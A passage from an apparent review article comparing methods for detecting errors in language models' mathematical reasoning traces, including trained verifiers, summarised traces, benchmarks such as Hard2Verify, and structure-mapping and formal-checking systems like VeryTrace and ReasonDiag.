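|---|---|---|---|
| OPV-32B | 81% | 85% | 62% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74% | 78% | 42% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 79% | 72% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 78% | 66% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 93% | 45% | 30% |

Training nearly doubled the share of flawed solutions that the 32-billion-parameter model rejected. Much of this improvement does not show in the published F1. The untrained model already had an F1 of 75.5, almost the same as Qwen3-Max-Preview, even though it missed more than half of the flawed solutions.

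The labelling rules may explain some of the verifier's lead in naming the exact error. The verifier had learned from labels that ignored small flaws, while the published critic prompt required checking every small inference. A critic that flagged a small flaw before the real error would get no credit for finding the right step.

On ProcessBench, the verifier gave the exact verdict for 80.9% of solutions, behind gpt-oss-120b at 84.7% and Qwen3-Max-Preview at 84.4%. ProcessBench solutions are easier to check and are labelled under different rules.

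None of these results shows how much the summaries helped. Wu and colleagues didn't test any critic on the same traces with and without summarising, so the verifier's success could come entirely from its training.

They also tried the verifier on 674,000 mathematics solutions from a public training set whose compilers had checked only the final answers. They flagged a solution if at least six of eight runs reported an error, and about 8% were flagged. Experts agreed with 44 of 50 flags, so the researchers estimate that at least 7% of the solutions contain faulty reasoning.

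The verifier also helped choose among answers to AIME 2025 problems. The abstract reports a rise from 55.2% to 73.3% for one model, but this took 64 answers per problem and 64 checks of each answer. Choosing the most common of the 64 answers gave 66.6%, so the verifier contributed less than seven of the 18 points. Both applications used the models' own final responses, without DeepSeek-V3's summaries.

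### What a summary can lose

A good summary of a trace leaves out abandoned attempts. This probably removes most of the trace's mistakes, since *ReasoningFlow* found that most wrong steps play no part in deriving the final answer. A critic that sees only the summary can't list these mistakes, and developers can't use its verdicts to reward or penalize each step of the original trace.

The summariser may also correct a mistake without anyone noticing. Suppose a model has to find the remainder when the sum of the divisors of 36 is divided by 4. It tries a few smaller numbers, guesses a pattern and answers 3, which happens to be right. A summariser that can do the calculation might write that the sum is 7 × 13 = 91, which leaves a remainder of 3. The critic would correctly approve this summary, although the original model never found the sum.

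The summarising prompt that Wu and colleagues published may encourage such repairs. It calls the trace a "standard solution", which implies that the trace is correct. It also tells the summariser to leave no logical gaps but not to add information. If the trace has a gap, the summariser can't follow both instructions.

Summarising can also introduce errors. Experts checked 50 flags and found six false alarms, two of which occurred because the final response left gaps in otherwise sound reasoning. DeepSeek-V3's longer summaries might have avoided these gaps, but nobody tested this.

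OPV-Bench can't show how often any of this happens, because its experts labelled the summaries rather than the original traces. If DeepSeek-V3 repaired an error while summarizing, the experts would have labelled the repaired step as correct, and a critic could get a perfect score without finding the original mistake.

Researchers could measure these losses with DeltaBench, where annotators have already marked the errors in full traces. The researchers could summarise each trace, have experts check which errors remain, and give a critic both versions. This would show how many important errors the summariser removes, and whether the critic finds more of them in the summary than in the full trace.

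### Clean text on hard problems

If messy text were the main obstacle, critics should do well on clean solutions even when the mathematics is difficult. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this by testing 29 critics and PRMs on 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. About 78% of the solutions are to open-ended problems, such as proofs, so a critic can't check them by comparing a final answer.

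The solutions contain naturally occurring errors, but they are final responses rather than traces. The prompt asked for only a formal proof divided into steps, so the solutions leave out whatever reasoning the models did first.

The labelling took over 500 hours. On average, an annotator spent 90 minutes grading each solution and reviewers spent another 63 minutes. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked a necessary justification or depended on an earlier wrong step. By this standard, 780 of the 1,860 steps were wrong. Only 42 solutions had no wrong steps, according to the published scores.

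The next table shows nine of the critics and PRMs. The last column is what ProcessBench calls F1, which measures how well a model both finds the first error and recognizes solutions without errors.

| Critic or PRM | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps flagged | First-error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.5% | 61.7% | 60.6 |
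| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.3% | 47.6% | 45.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 21.3 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 80.0% | 48.4% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 37.3 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 93.5% | 12.7% | 28.7 |

The PRMs' percentages seem to come from only about half of the solutions, so small differences between PRMs and critics mean little.

The strongest critics found most of the wrong steps, while weaker ones accepted almost everything. Pandit and colleagues looked at the mistakes of one mid-ranking critic, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, and found that it often accepted claims with incomplete justification. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held at one point and then treated it as true everywhere. The critic approved the step without mentioning the generalization.

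ReasonFlux-PRM flagged only about one wrong step in eight. Zou and colleagues trained it mainly to judge long traces, so a set of formal proofs may not suit it. Still, this direct comparison of its step scores with human labels gives little reason to think that the PRM can locate errors on hard problems.

Clean text alone therefore doesn't make errors easy to find. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had a first-error score of 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 here, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Both benchmarks contain orderly solutions, so messiness can't explain the drop. Possible causes are harder problems, subtler mistakes by stronger models, and stricter labelling, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

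The form of a trace probably matters too, at least for strong critics. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 did far better on Hard2Verify than on DeltaBench, although many DeltaBench problems are easier. The two benchmarks' labels follow different rules, which may explain some of the gap. If the pattern is real, rewriting traces as clean solutions would mostly help critics that already understand the mathematics.

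### How to ask for the verdict

The form of the question also affects the results. Pandit and colleagues compared asking a critic for the first wrong step with asking it to judge every step and taking the first one it marked wrong. Judging every step raised the first-error score of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52.5 to 62.8 and that of GPT-5 from 69.7 to 75.7, but lowered that of Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6. The researchers suggest that the longer task makes a critic inspect each step more closely, which helps only if it can judge the steps well.

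Setting gpt-oss-120b to high reasoning effort instead of low also raised its step-level score from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over 4 to 16 low-effort runs of the smaller gpt-oss-20b made almost no difference. This fits the jury results on the same benchmark, where keeping only the flags that two of three runs agreed on didn't help either.

Pandit and colleagues are optimistic that checking is easier than solving. When the three models judged their own solutions, the share of steps they judged correctly was usually higher than the share they had written correctly. This is easy to achieve. If a critic approves every step, the two shares are equal, even though it has found no errors. A critic exceeds that baseline whenever it flags more wrong steps than right ones.

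### Marking the structure of the full trace

A summary loses information. *ReasoningLens* (2026) describes a system that keeps the trace and adds a map of it. The system first splits the trace at words such as "but" and "wait". A language model then groups the pieces into blocks, such as reasoning steps, checks and intermediate answers, and links the blocks to show where the reasoning model continued, checked or abandoned a line of reasoning.

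A separate part of the system looks for errors. It reads the trace in portions and keeps compressed notes on earlier passages so that it can detect contradictions with them. It can also call external tools to check doubtful points.

The researchers tested the system on LensBench, the 130 long traces into which GPT-5.4 had inserted errors. The traces include self-corrections. People reviewed every example and discarded those with incoherent edits or ambiguous errors. In one trace, a model calculates the probability that three random points on a circle form an acute triangle. GPT-5.4 changed an integral from 1/8 to 1/4 and later inserted a false formula for the chance that points lie on a semicircle. The trace still ends with the correct answer, 1/4.

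The system's overall F1 was 82.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the underlying model and 66.3% with Qwen3-32B. The next table shows recall by type of error. The number of labels is inferred from the published percentages.

| Type | Labels | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overthinking | 213 | 88.3% | 84.5% |
| Formal errors, such as arithmetic and syntax | 86 | 86.0% | 41.9% |
| Logical errors | 85 | 48.2% | 25.9% |
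| Unsafe content | 33 | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Errors of knowledge | 21 | 66.7% | 38.1% |

More than half of the labels mark overthinking or unsafe content, which a critic looking for false steps wouldn't have to report. Without these two types, F1 falls to about 74% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 41% for Qwen3-32B. Even the stronger model missed more than half of the logical errors.

We can't tell from these scores whether the map or the notes helped, because the researchers don't report how the same models did when they read the trace without them. The map also contains mistakes. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about one in five of the blocks that the researchers could match to the reference map had the wrong type.

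### Turning the steps into a program

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and translates reasoning into a form that a computer can partly check. One language model reads only the problem and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. A second model then translates the reasoning into steps, each of which is an assumption, a calculation, a deduction or the conclusion. For each step, it must list the facts and earlier steps that the step relies on.

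The first model doesn't see the reasoning because it might otherwise leave out a constraint that the reasoning violates. In the divisor problem, a step in the translated reasoning might set b to 1 + 3 + 9 and record the result as 12. The program calculates 13 and reports an error. It also checks that no step relies on a later one, and that the results satisfy any constraints written as formulas. A language model judges the deductions and anything else that the program can't calculate. If a check fails, the original model receives the location of the failure and an explanation, and tries again up to five times.

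The next table shows the results for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning-trained model. The model had to guide a simulated robot past obstacles in the planning problems and work out family relationships from short stories in the others. Chain-of-Verification is an older method in which a model writes questions to check its own answer.

| Method | AIME 2025 | Robot planning | Family relationships |
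|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 83.3% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 86.7% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| VeryTrace | 90.0% | 89.3% | 70.0% |

VeryTrace's gain in planning is large, but on AIME it solved only two more of the 30 problems than the model did without checking, and one more than the model did with Chain-of-Verification. It had no advantage on problems about family relationships, where the program could run less than 3% of the calculation checks and a language model had to do the rest.

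In another test, Zhong and colleagues replaced the program's constraint and calculation checks with a language model's judgement. Success fell from 91% to 84% on medium-sized planning problems and from 82% to 77% on large ones. Running the calculations therefore seems worthwhile when a task has many of them. The number of correct AIME answers fell by two.

The traces in these experiments weren't ordinary, because the model was prompted to write numbered steps, as small as possible, with the premises and calculations listed separately. The experiments also mainly measured whether the final answer improved, not how many errors the system found.

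The only separate test of error detection used ProcessBench's short solutions to grade-school problems, where the errors are natural. VeryTrace caught 90.3% of the errors and wrongly rejected 11.4% of the correct solutions, for an accuracy of 89.5%. On the same part of ProcessBench, Wu and colleagues got 94.3% from the untrained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with an ordinary prompt and eight votes. The tests may have used different samples, but there is no sign that the translation improves detection on short solutions.

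Self-correction would also be a problem, because VeryTrace accepts a solution only if every step passes. If a model wrote that 1 + 3 + 9 is 12 and corrected this in the next line, the first line would fail and VeryTrace would reject the whole trace. The translator could leave the mistake out, but then it would have the same problem as a summariser. Long traces would also take a lot of computation, since the number of checks grows with the number of steps.

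### Finding where an error began

A critic may notice a mistake only when it leads to something obviously wrong, which can be much later in the trace. The first error can also be hard to define. Wu and colleagues give an example in which a model had to minimize an expression in a, b and c. It assumed that a = b because the expression was symmetric, found the correct minimum, then returned to the case where a and b differ and asserted without proof that the values there were larger. Their verifier marked the original assumption as the error. One could also say that the assumption was a reasonable place to start and that the error was the later assertion.

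*When the Chain Breaks* presents ReasonDiag, a system that helps people trace an error to its source. Its designers first surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning-trained models. Some looked first at the model's plan, others at key assumptions or results, and one looked for errors where the model repeated itself. Several checked claims against web searches or their own knowledge, and one wanted a tool that would review every step and flag possible errors.

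ReasonDiag treats each sentence as a step and skips sentences that make no checkable claim, such as "Let us consider this approach". A language model then identifies each remaining step's premises, which are the earlier steps it depends on, using the method of Mukherjee and colleagues. ReasonDiag checks facts by searching the web. To check logic, a language model translates each step and its premises into formulas, and a program called Z3 tests whether the step follows from the premises.

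Separating the two checks helps locate the source of an error. In the researchers' example, a model has to calculate how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It gives the launch year as 1992 instead of 1990, then subtracts 1992 from 2025. The subtraction is valid given that year, so the error is in the launch year. ReasonDiag draws arcs between connected steps so a reader can trace a wrong result back to the claim that caused it.

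The same links could spread a false alarm. If the system wrongly rejected a correct launch date, every later step that used the date would look doubtful too. The designers accept some false alarms in order to catch as many errors as possible. The system flags a factual claim when sources conflict or when it finds none, so it may flag a true but obscure fact. Users can check the evidence behind each flag and decide for themselves.

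Missing links could also cause false alarms, because Z3 might reject a sound step if one of its premises is missing. The researchers chose this method of finding premises because it found 90% of them in earlier tests. If a step needs three premises and the system has a 90% chance of finding each one, it will find all three only 73% of the time (0.9³). Those earlier tests used conventional solutions, and premises may be harder to find in a trace that changes direction.

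The researchers designed ReasonDiag for traces with dozens to more than a hundred steps. They evaluated it with two case studies, interviews with 16 people and a technical test of its error detection, and report that it helped users understand traces, find wrong steps and work out their causes. More false alarms are tolerable when a reader can check the evidence and dismiss them than when an automatic system acts on every flag.
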